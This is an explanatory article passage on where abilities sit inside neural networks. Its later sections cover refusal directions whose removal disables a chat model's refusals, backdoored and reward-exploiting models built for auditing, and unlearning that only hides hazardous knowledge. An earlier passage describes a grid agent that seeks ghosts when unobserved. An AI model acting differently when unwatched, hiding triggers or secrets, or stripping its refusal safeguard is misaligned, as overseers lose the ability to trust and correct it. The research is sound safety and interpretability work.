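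Even these heads aren't needed for every task. The model could still rhyme and swear as well as before without the one just described. Removing another lowered its HellaSwag score by 48 points but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by only 0.2.

Universal heads are localized but entangled with several abilities, so removing them can't remove one ability selectively. Bair and colleagues filtered them out of their lists of task-specific heads. The small loss on general tests therefore partly results from that choice, and it doesn't mean that maths depends only on heads that do nothing else.

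### Hazardous knowledge

The method worked much less well on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry from 53.2% to 50.0% and cybersecurity from 45.9% to 43.3%. Testing the heads one by one didn't reveal any whose removal lowered the scores much more.

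The seemingly far better result from the smaller Llama models may be misleading. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing one head cut the WMDP biology score from 56.5% to 26.0%, where guessing would give 25%. It also cut the MMLU score to chance but left most other scores about the same. WMDP and MMLU have nearly the same format, so Bair and colleagues think this head handles the format of the questions. The model may still be able to write out all of its hazardous knowledge when asked in another way.

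Knowledge of this kind consists of many separate facts. Evidence from single neurons suggests that models spread facts over many neurons in their MLP layers, so switching off attention heads would be a poor way to find them.

### Do larger models localize more?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly. Their own results on GSM8K don't bear this out:

| Model | Score before | Points lost | Share of score lost |
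|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% |

The smallest Llama model lost the fewest points in its family, but it also started with a low score. Larger Llama models lost a smaller share of their original scores. In the Qwen family, the middle model lost the most by either measure. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen oddly started with a lower score than the 3-billion one, which suggests that the test didn't measure the larger model's maths properly.

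On the coding benchmark MBPP, the drop in score depended far more on model family than on model size. The three Llama models each lost 20–22% of their score, while the three Qwen models each lost more than 90%.

Some better evidence for an effect of size comes from checking whether the heads found with one test also matter for another test of the same ability. Removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered plain arithmetic scores by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 54 points in the 3-billion one, but by only 2 points in the 1-billion one. The smallest model's "maths heads" may therefore do something that word problems need and arithmetic doesn't, such as writing out a solution. These results cover one ability in one family of models, so it would be premature to call them a trend.

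Removing five heads also takes away a larger share of the heads in a small model, about 1% in Llama-3.2-1B compared with about 0.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Two families of parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues were less successful at separating abilities, even in small networks where they knew exactly what the tasks were. They trained networks on two families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple tasks of the kind described earlier, with three bits each, and a combined task of computing the parity of all nine bits. The families used different bits, so a network had no obvious reason to share neurons between them.

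The combined task probably builds on the simple ones, so an ability like this can't be fully separate from its simpler parts. In a related experiment with four simple tasks of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit combined task within two billion examples when their training included the simple tasks, compared with none of the 40 trained on the combined task alone.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep one family's combined task and eliminate the other's. Starting with the neurons that mattered least for the task they wanted to keep, they removed as many as they could while brief retraining still restored that task's accuracy to 98%. In some networks, this also eliminated the unwanted task. In others, a little training brought part of it back. The outcome could differ between networks with the same width and tasks, depending on the random seed. So whether two abilities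 are entangled can be partly an accident of training, like the accidental sharing of neurons in the toy networks of Lecomte and colleagues.

In these networks, too, some neurons had high ablation scores for most of the tasks in both families. A penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero reduced this entanglement, but applying it requires further training.

### Pruning a model down to Python

When Michaud and colleagues cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a model of Python code, random pruning performed as well as careful pruning only after further training. In one comparison, they removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual stream's dimensions. By the time the carefully pruned model had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

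This is weaker evidence against localization than it looks, because the importance estimates were much less accurate for stream dimensions than for neurons. Their correlation with the true ablation scores, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.80 for neurons and 0.05 for stream dimensions. Choosing dimensions by these estimates is close to choosing them at random, so that part of the comparison was almost certain to give this result.

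### How both results can hold

Retraining is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Ablation measures what the model depends on now, while pruning followed by retraining measures how easily the remaining parts can take over. Bair and colleagues did not retrain their models. A model without its two main maths heads might relearn arithmetic quickly, and the ability would then be localized by the first measure but easy to restore by the second. The second measure matters for deleting a dangerous ability from an open model, because users can retrain the model.

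The studies also removed different parts of the network. Attention heads move information between tokens, and neurons process it. If thousands of neurons help to add two numbers, all of them may depend on two heads to move the numbers to the position where the neurons add them. Arithmetic would then be localized in heads and distributed over neurons.

Removing five heads tests whether they are necessary, whereas cutting a model down to the parts that matter for Python tests whether those parts are sufficient. Bair and colleagues tried a rough version of the second test in preliminary experiments. They kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, and the models performed poorly. This suggests that their maths heads are necessary for maths but far from sufficient on their own.

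Predicting Python code is a much broader function than arithmetic. It draws on English for the comments, arithmetic, and knowledge of the program's subject. A model may have no distinct set of Python neurons because Python needs most of what the model knows.

### Single weights that ruin a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a *super weight*, can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to guessing. According to *The Super Weight*, a summary by Apple, where the researchers did the work, Llama-7B has just one, in an early MLP layer. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

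Finding a super weight takes one run of the model. In the last matrix of an MLP layer, the entry Wᵢⱼ connects neuron j to coordinate i of the residual stream. If neuron j and coordinate i both have enormous values, Wᵢⱼ is probably a super weight. In the models that Yu and colleagues studied, the enormous value then stays in the same coordinate through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Among other effects, it lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", which the model predicts far too often without the super weight.

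The finding has held up for the models it came from. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the published super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. Removing suspected super weights from five other models had no effect, and they conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose the weights in those five models by size alone, and the original work had already found that most very large weights don't matter. These models may well have super weights that nobody has located.

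Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for individual neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. Masking between 3 and 10 neurons was enough to destroy a model's language ability. With three masked, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered simple factual questions with garbled characters.

Mixture-of-experts models can be just as fragile. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model then produced repetitive, uninformative text. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on a company blog, reports that removing one weight from each of those three experts does similar damage. Wesel found no such weights in three other mixture-of-experts models and suggests two explanations, neither of which has been tested. One of the three models, Moonlight, was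 trained with the Muon optimizer, which may produce fewer extreme values than Adam. The way Qwen3 spreads tokens over its experts may also let them specialize more.

A super weight is about as localized as anything in a network can be, but we learn almost nothing from it about where an ability is. Removing it makes arithmetic, grammar and recall fail together, much as unplugging a computer stops every program. If we measured localization only by the damage to one ability, every ability in Llama-7B would appear to be in the same weight.

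### Facts fail before in-context learning

Pruning much larger parts of a model can do less harm, and it affects some abilities earlier than others. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared recall of facts from training with the use of information in the prompt. Removing more than about 30% of the weights significantly reduced recall, but the models could still find answers in a supplied text, or learn a new pattern from examples, after losing 60–70%. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same difference, so it doesn't seem to be specific to pruning.

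A likely reason is that facts take up space. If a model already stores nearly as many facts as its weights can hold, it must lose some when a large share of those weights is removed. Looking up an answer in the prompt is one procedure that works for any text, and it may need far fewer weights.

Later results partly agree. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit also damaged recall more than the ability to answer from a supplied text. *UniComp* found that ordinary pruning hurt reasoning more than knowledge, but reasoning differs from finding an answer in a text.

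An ability that depends on a few components can survive the loss of most of a model if those components remain, so in-context abilities aren't necessarily distributed just because they survive so much pruning. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads they had identified for retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 57% of 49 questions about supplied passages to answering none. Pruning methods try to keep the weights that matter most, so they would tend to spare such heads.

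### Other parts can compensate

Ablation can also miss components that matter, because later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss when a head is ablated. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. The repair varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

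Some of this repair is a side effect of the model rescaling the residual stream before it makes a prediction. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and contains 4 units of evidence for the right answer, which gives 0.4 after rescaling. Removing a head that supplies 1 of those units should lower this to 0.3. But if the removal also shortens the stream to 9, the result is 3/9, or 0.33, and a third of the expected drop disappears. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally reduce the evidence for an answer but stop doing so when a head that supports it is removed.

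Compensation is a particular problem for Bair and colleagues' search. If two heads can replace each other, performance drops only when both are off. With 2% of heads off in each run, a given pair is off together in about one run in 2,500, so this would almost certainly not happen in 100 runs. The search therefore finds mostly heads without a backup. An ability with many backups would appear to depend on no heads, which may explain the weak results on hazardous knowledge.

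*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a more general problem, in which several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour. Incompatible explanations may then pass the same ablation test, and more data from that test won't distinguish them. Researchers need different interventions, such as removing suspected backups together.

### The important place may not be the best place to edit

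People often try to locate a function so that they can change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact helps in editing it. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the original activations at one layer, and checks whether the right answer comes back. If it does, the fact seems to pass through that layer. But the strength of this recovery at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer would change the fact.

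An edit can change what a model outputs by adding a stronger signal for the new answer, without erasing the old fact where the model stores it. Several layers may be able to add that signal.

Super weights are an even starker example. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, including its super weights, and accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. Weights that a model depends on this heavily are poor choices for further training because changing them easily breaks the model.

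### What to compare the damage with

*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because it tested many places without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods can fail in similar ways, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For ablation, removing random parts of the trained network is a more informative control.

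Bair and colleagues ran this test on one of their six models, and their maths heads passed easily. Ma and colleagues' calculation heads did not always pass. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80% of the answers to calculation questions stayed much the same when they suppressed the calculation heads, compared with 70% when they suppressed an equal number of random heads. One random set isn't enough for a firm conclusion, because the smallest possible p-value with B sets is 1/(B + 1). A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 sets.

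Random heads are also a weak comparison, because most heads do little on their own. A harder test is to suppress the heads for a different ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 33% of answers to recall questions stayed much the same after suppressing the heads for finding information in a text, compared with 38% after suppressing the recall heads. By that measure, the recall heads were no more specific to recall than the others. They were more specific by another of Ma and colleagues' measures, which scores how close each new answer is to the old one.

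The tests for collateral damage can also miss some of it. Bair and colleagues' four general tests all let the model choose between given answers, while GSM8K and the coding tests require it to write. A model can write nonsense and still choose well. Without its super weights, OLMo-7B had a perplexity of about 42,000 and still got 60.5% of the four-choice science questions right, down from 73.3%. Heads that a model needs for writing long answers could therefore be mistaken for maths or coding heads. This objection doesn't apply to the maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B, because they also mattered on the arithmetic test, where the model only had to choose. The coding heads haven't been tested this way, and removing them from Qwen-2.5-7B also lowered its HellaSwag score by 9 points. A small average loss can also hide complete failures on rare inputs, as it does in pruned image classifiers.

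## Can training be made to localize a function?

In several of the toy models, the loss was the same whether one component performed a function or several shared it. If language models are similar, the location of a function depends more on training than on the function itself, and developers could choose that location in advance. Researchers have tried to do this by controlling which weights each piece of training text updates, and by penalizing connections between neurons or limiting their number.

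To localize a function in chosen components, a training method has to let the network learn the function about as well as it would with ordinary training, and removing those components afterward has to eliminate the function. The function's absence after removal doesn't show localization by itself, because the network may never have learned the function.

### Gradient routing

Training normally lets every weight learn from every example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the experimenter decide which part of the network learns from which example. As the gradient passes back through a chosen layer, they multiply its value at each neuron by a mask that depends on the example:

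routed gradient = mask × ordinary gradient

A mask of 1 lets the gradient pass through the neuron as usual. If the mask is 0, the gradient stops there, so that example doesn't update the weights leading into the neuron. The mask doesn't change the activations, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The digits don't require this division, since a network trained on only one of the two sets can also encode the other with little error.

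"Gradient Routing" trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate also aligned with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", whose gradients had not been routed. The paper calls this effect *absorption*. Its proposed explanation is that routing creates a useful feature in the chosen place, the feature then helps to predict related text, and little error remains to make the network learn it again elsewhere.

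Absorption gives routing an advantage over *data filtering*, which leaves unwanted text out of training. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They routed parts of these forest stories to extra neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories. They then tested whether the knowledge was gone by retraining the model on 64 forest stories and measuring how much of it came back. When labels covered only some of the forest stories, routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, because a filtered model learns normally from every story the labels miss. But routing made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

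The drawback was more obvious in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the rest of the network had evidently come to depend on them for other things. Virology text showed the larger increase, as intended, only after the model was retrained for 32 steps on web text and a few steps on two virology examples. The increases were then 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

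Routing can also separate goals. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid, and could only sometimes see which one it had reached. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see the outcome and to seek nearby ghosts when they couldn't. The researchers then routed the two outcomes to separate experts during training and used only the diamond expert afterward. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods did with 30%.

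### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems with masking the gradient at a neuron. The mask stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, which distorts what they learn, and it doesn't protect the weights that carry the neuron's output to the residual stream. The paper's method, *selective gradient masking*, computes every gradient normally and then zeroes the gradients of the protected weights just before the update.

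They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, and trained it on English Wikipedia. The aim was to put biology, about 4% of the text, in the reserved weights. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, and training treated three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
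|---|---|---|
| labelled as biology | all | reserved weights only |
| labelled as other topics | all except the reserved weights | all except the reserved weights |
| unlabelled | all | all |

For the middle row, Shilov and colleagues used only 10% of the non-biology text to train the model to work without its reserved weights. The rest of that text was unlabelled, as was any biology that the classifier had missed. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

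To find out which weights learn from unlabelled text, they trained smaller models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the function to remove, and then measured gradients without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the rest, and English text did the opposite. This supports the idea of absorption, that weights which already predict some Spanish also learn most from new Spanish. But the other weights had gradients of similar size for both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why they learned so little Spanish.

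In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the weights meant to hold Spanish were removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information in the unlabeled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the masked model. On general topics such as history and culture, it would need about 95% as much, so masking wasted roughly 5% of the compute. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are related to biology, it would need 62%. The figure for these related subjects was 93% when only biology articles were filtered out of the training data, and 33% when the related articles were filtered out too.

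On biology, the figure after removal was 1%, compared with 4–5% for the filtered models. The model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to get back to an ordinary model's loss, about as many as the filtered models needed. An ordinary model needed only 50 steps after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

However, the masked model hadn't learned much biology in the first place. Even with its reserved weights on, it did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. So most of the apparent removal was a failure to learn. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also update the embeddings and the output weights of the MLP layers. It matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute before removal and 12% after, which is better evidence that training can put biology in a chosen place.

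### Modules for virology and other subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method meant to let localized knowledge be used as well as removed. A vetted laboratory could have a model that knows virology, while other users have the same model without that knowledge. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP layer. Text on that subject always updates its module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. The model usually processes general text with no modules on, but occasionally with a random one so that it doesn't get worse when a module is on.

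They measured performance as a *compute ratio*, which is 0.5 if a model does as well as an ordinary one halfway through training. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on average on topics whose module was on, so it learned them nearly as well as an ordinary model. With the deadline module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen such stories. Evidently, most of what a model needs to predict these stories is common to all stories, and the module contains only the small part specific to deadlines.

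A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the main MLP. Switching modules off had about the same effect as filtering, and the removed knowledge was similarly hard to recover by fine-tuning on a small sample. With half the labels missing, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. Roland and colleagues also found that all four modules could be on at once without worsening the model's performance on virology, so one training run gives 16 combinations of active modules.

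A simpler method, LoRA, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. It trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. But it did worse than GRAM when labels were missing or when several sets of extra weights were on at once.

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, apparently the largest scale any of these methods had reached by late 2026. In experiments from 50 million parameters up, larger models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size at virology, though they still got better at it as they grew. Nobody has worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

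### Memorization sinks

Unlike a subject such as virology, which has its own vocabulary, a memorized passage may consist entirely of ordinary language. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. When they later removed neurons to try to delete the repeated stories, the model's general ability suffered. Memorized strings of random tokens were easier to remove.

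They then tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories trained only the memorization neurons and all other text trained only the general neurons. This failed. The general neurons learned less because they no longer learned from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons also still damaged the model, and the damage grew as training went on. The memorization neurons still contribute to predictions when their gradients are masked, so the general neurons learn to rely on them. The same thing may have happened in the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model. Selective gradient masking and GRAM reduce this problem by training on some text with the reserved weights turned off.

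Ghosal and colleagues solved this by controlling which neurons are active, without altering the gradients. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are always on. The other 30% are *memorization sinks*. Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks every time the passage appears. In the main experiment, this subset was 30% of the sinks. All the active neurons learn. After training, the researchers remove all the sinks.

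The method depends on forgetting. When the shared neurons, which are always on, memorize a detail of one passage, training on other passages tends to overwrite it. The passage's sinks keep the detail because they are off for most other text. When the passage appears again, its sinks already predict the detail, so training puts less pressure on the shared neurons to memorize it again. Grammar and vocabulary survive in the shared neurons because every passage reinforces them.

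With its sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them, while an ordinary model's loss on them was near zero. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized and new text. Some memorization therefore remained in the shared neurons.

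This method localizes memorization as a whole much better than it localizes any one passage. Each passage uses 9% of the MLP neurons as its sinks, and if these subsets are random, any two passages share 30% of their sinks. Deleting one passage's sinks would probably damage many others.

### Penalties on neurons and connections

Routing chooses a location for a function. Penalties can instead make it expensive for any function to spread out. In the parity experiments, Michaud and colleagues used a *group lasso* penalty, which treats all the weights leading into and out of a neuron as one group g:

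R = Σ_g √(sum of squared weights in group g)

They added λR to the loss. The square root makes this penalty different from weight decay. In the earlier example, one neuron with two weights of 1 computed the same function as four neurons with two weights of 0.5 each, and weight decay penalized both equally. Here the penalty is √2, or about 1.4, for the single neuron and 4 × √0.5, or about 2.8, for the four. In general, splitting a function equally among k identical neurons multiplies the penalty by √k.

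Michaud and colleagues took a network that had learned both families of parity tasks and trained it further on one family's combined task, with a penalty of strength λ = 0.001. They could then remove more neurons without losing that task, but retraining could not restore the other family's combined task at any level of pruning. The penalty had concentrated one function and erased the other, so this doesn't show that a network can keep both in separate places. The penalty also made Llama-3.2-1B easier to prune but slightly raised its loss on Python code. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining was more efficient overall.

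Clune and colleagues used *connection costs*, which penalize the wiring between neurons, in simulated evolution. In 2023, Ziming Liu and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent in a method called brain-inspired modular training. The method gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes each weight by its absolute value times the distance it spans. The penalty is smaller when neurons that work together are close to each other, so the method sometimes swaps neurons to shorten their connections. This can separate independent calculations in small networks. But Béna and Goodman found that groups of neurons with few connections between them don't necessarily perform different functions.

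### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections directly. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting the number of connections discourages it.

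The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

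The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double marks, and the head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

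These results are strong evidence that training affects how many connections a function needs, because the comparison holds overall loss constant. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Current chips are built for dense blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues think that sparse models of this kind will probably never be as efficient. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made the models more capable and their circuits smaller, but the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this was still difficult a year later.

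Even in these models, some concepts were spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. But the remaining weights seem easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of them each have a clear role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### What each method needs to know in advance

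| Method | What it needs to know | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and GRAM | which text involves the function, at least in part | 5 billion parameters |
| Selective gradient masking | the same, plus some text that doesn't involve it | 254 million |
| Memorization sinks | which passages are repeats of each other | 1.7 billion |
| Group lasso, as used on the parity tasks | examples of the function to keep | 1 billion |
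| Weight sparsity | nothing about the function | tens of millions of nonzero weights |

The methods that scale best need the most information about the training text. Absorption reduces this need, since labelling half of the relevant text can be enough. But most of these experiments removed labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, which may differ too much from the labelled ones for the reserved weights to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list these non-random errors as an open question. Memorization sinks tolerated wrong identifiers on 10% of repeats but worked much less well at 50%.

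Training for weight sparsity needs no labels, but it doesn't determine where a function goes, so someone still has to find it. Gao and colleagues located each function using examples of its task. They were optimistic about tracing the quotation-mark circuit without such examples, because its main parts had only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The main parts of the nesting circuit had 283, and the researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing what task to look for.

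## Where do known safety-relevant behaviours sit?

Developers rarely choose where a safety-relevant behaviour goes, so researchers usually have to look for it in a finished model. This is easiest when they already know the behaviour and can produce it at will, which lets them compare the model with and without it. They have reported such behaviours as directions in the activations, sets of neurons and sets of weights, which are different claims. A direction shows where a signal travels, but thousands of neurons may contribute to it. A small share of the weights can also involve every neuron. In Llama-2-7B, 1% of the weights in the layers is about 65 million, enough to give each MLP neuron more than 180.

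### Refusal as a direction

The best-studied case is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in the residual stream was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it from models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests made them largely stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. This localization makes refusal a fragile safeguard, because a small change to the model can disable it.

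Later research found more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for several directions at right angles to each other, b₁, b₂, …, such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with no λ below zero)

also controls refusal. They found sets of up to five in all the models they tested. The original direction does control refusal, then, but so do many others. Five dimensions out of several thousand is still very compact.

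Models also refuse for different reasons, such as a safety policy, a missing ability or an unclear request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction, with the safety-related ones more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all refusals share, while other features determine the style of each kind.

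Recognizing that a request is harmful seems to be separate from refusing it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Some prompts stopped a model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful. So perhaps only the last step, which turns a judgement into a refusal, is compact.

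### Safety neurons and safety weights

Other researchers looked for the parts of the network that produce refusals. Wei and colleagues (2024) scored individual weights by how much a model's refusals depended on them and called the top-scoring ones safety-critical. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified neurons responsible for safety behaviour. If these sets are a real property of the model, repeating either method with a different collection of harmful requests should give roughly the same set.

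Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by running four published methods on ten collections each. They measured overlap as the number of components in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets would score 1. They then removed the components that also ranked as important for harmless requests and measured again. For one method, which looks for a block of safety layers, they could not reproduce the original result. The other methods gave these results (ranges cover different cut-offs):

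| Method and model | What it selects | Overlap | After removing generally useful components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B | weights, by effect on the loss | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B | weights, by effect on the output | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B | rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | extra weights added by safety training | 0.39 | 0.08 |

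Li and colleagues conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably. There does seem to be a stable core, though. The overlap figures look worse than they are because a ten-way overlap is a strict measure. If ten sets of equal size have an overlap of 0.29, between 31% and 80% of each set is common to all ten, depending on how the remainders overlap. Ten random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common.

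The drop in the last column is more of a problem because it shows that much of this core also matters for harmless requests. This makes sense, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Refusal is therefore localized to a small set of directions, but the weights behind it also support general abilities. One reason to look for "safety weights" is to freeze them while a customer finetunes the model, but this would also freeze weights that the customer's task may need.

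### What finetuning changes

Refusal comes from a long process of safety training, but researchers can also implant a behaviour and check whether a method finds it. Shone and Dunlap studied three kinds of models made for this purpose. A model with a *backdoor* misbehaves only when a trigger appears in its input. In *emergent misalignment*, a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up another model's trait from text that model wrote, even though the text doesn't mention the trait.

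Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compare the two models to find the neurons responsible for the new behaviour. They interpret a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most and by using the J-lens. This tool translates the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream into words the model becomes more likely to produce.

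Finetuning has been found to reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so auditors can still use descriptions of the base model's neurons after finetuning. This also suggests that implanting a behaviour requires few new neuron functions, and that finetuning mostly has to change when existing neurons activate and how strongly.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes how they tested whether this helps an auditor. They collected 68 finetuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Some had learned false facts, some exploited flaws in their reward, and some gave hints about a secret word but never admitted what it was. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which did not know what any model had been trained to do. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools:

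| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| the model's outputs | 40% |
| the outputs and the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| the same, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

Of the gain of 35 percentage points, 21 came from seeing how finetuning had changed the model and 14 from the neuron readings. The readings helped when the outputs didn't reveal the behaviour. For example, one model talked about Israeli food only if the date was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned that year, but the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using descriptions of what each model had learned.

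### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers also use finetuning to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and this knowledge doesn't seem to depend on a few attention heads. The usual check is a multiple-choice test. With four choices, a score near 25% looks like success because it is what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models trained by various methods to forget cybersecurity. According to 凤凰网, instead of asking for a letter, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

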